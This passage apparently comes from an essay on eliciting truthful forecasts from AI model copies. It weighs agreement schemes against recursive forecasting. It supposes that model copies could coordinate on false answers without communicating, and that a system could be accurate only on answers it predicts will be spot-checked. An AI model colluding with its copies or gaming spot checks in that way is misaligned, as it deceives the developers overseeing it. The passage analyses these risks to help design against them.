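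False agreement may also be easier for copies of one model. Srinivasan and colleagues consider it very unlikely that everyone in a market would swap "yes" and "no", because this would take so much coordination. But copies might do this without communicating, if each can work out what the others will do.

Giving each copy different documents would make their evidence more varied, but they would still interpret it in similar ways. Using models from different companies would help somewhat, though their errors overlap too. A developer could measure the problem by checking how often the copies make the same mistakes on questions with known answers.

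Recursive forecasting doesn't need independent forecasters, because the eventual result exposes errors that all the copies share. The developer of an agreement scheme could get some of the same protection by checking a random sample of answers against the truth. But these checks would encourage accuracy only on questions that the system predicts someone might check, and it could easily infer that nobody will ever learn how a cheaper thermostat would have sold.
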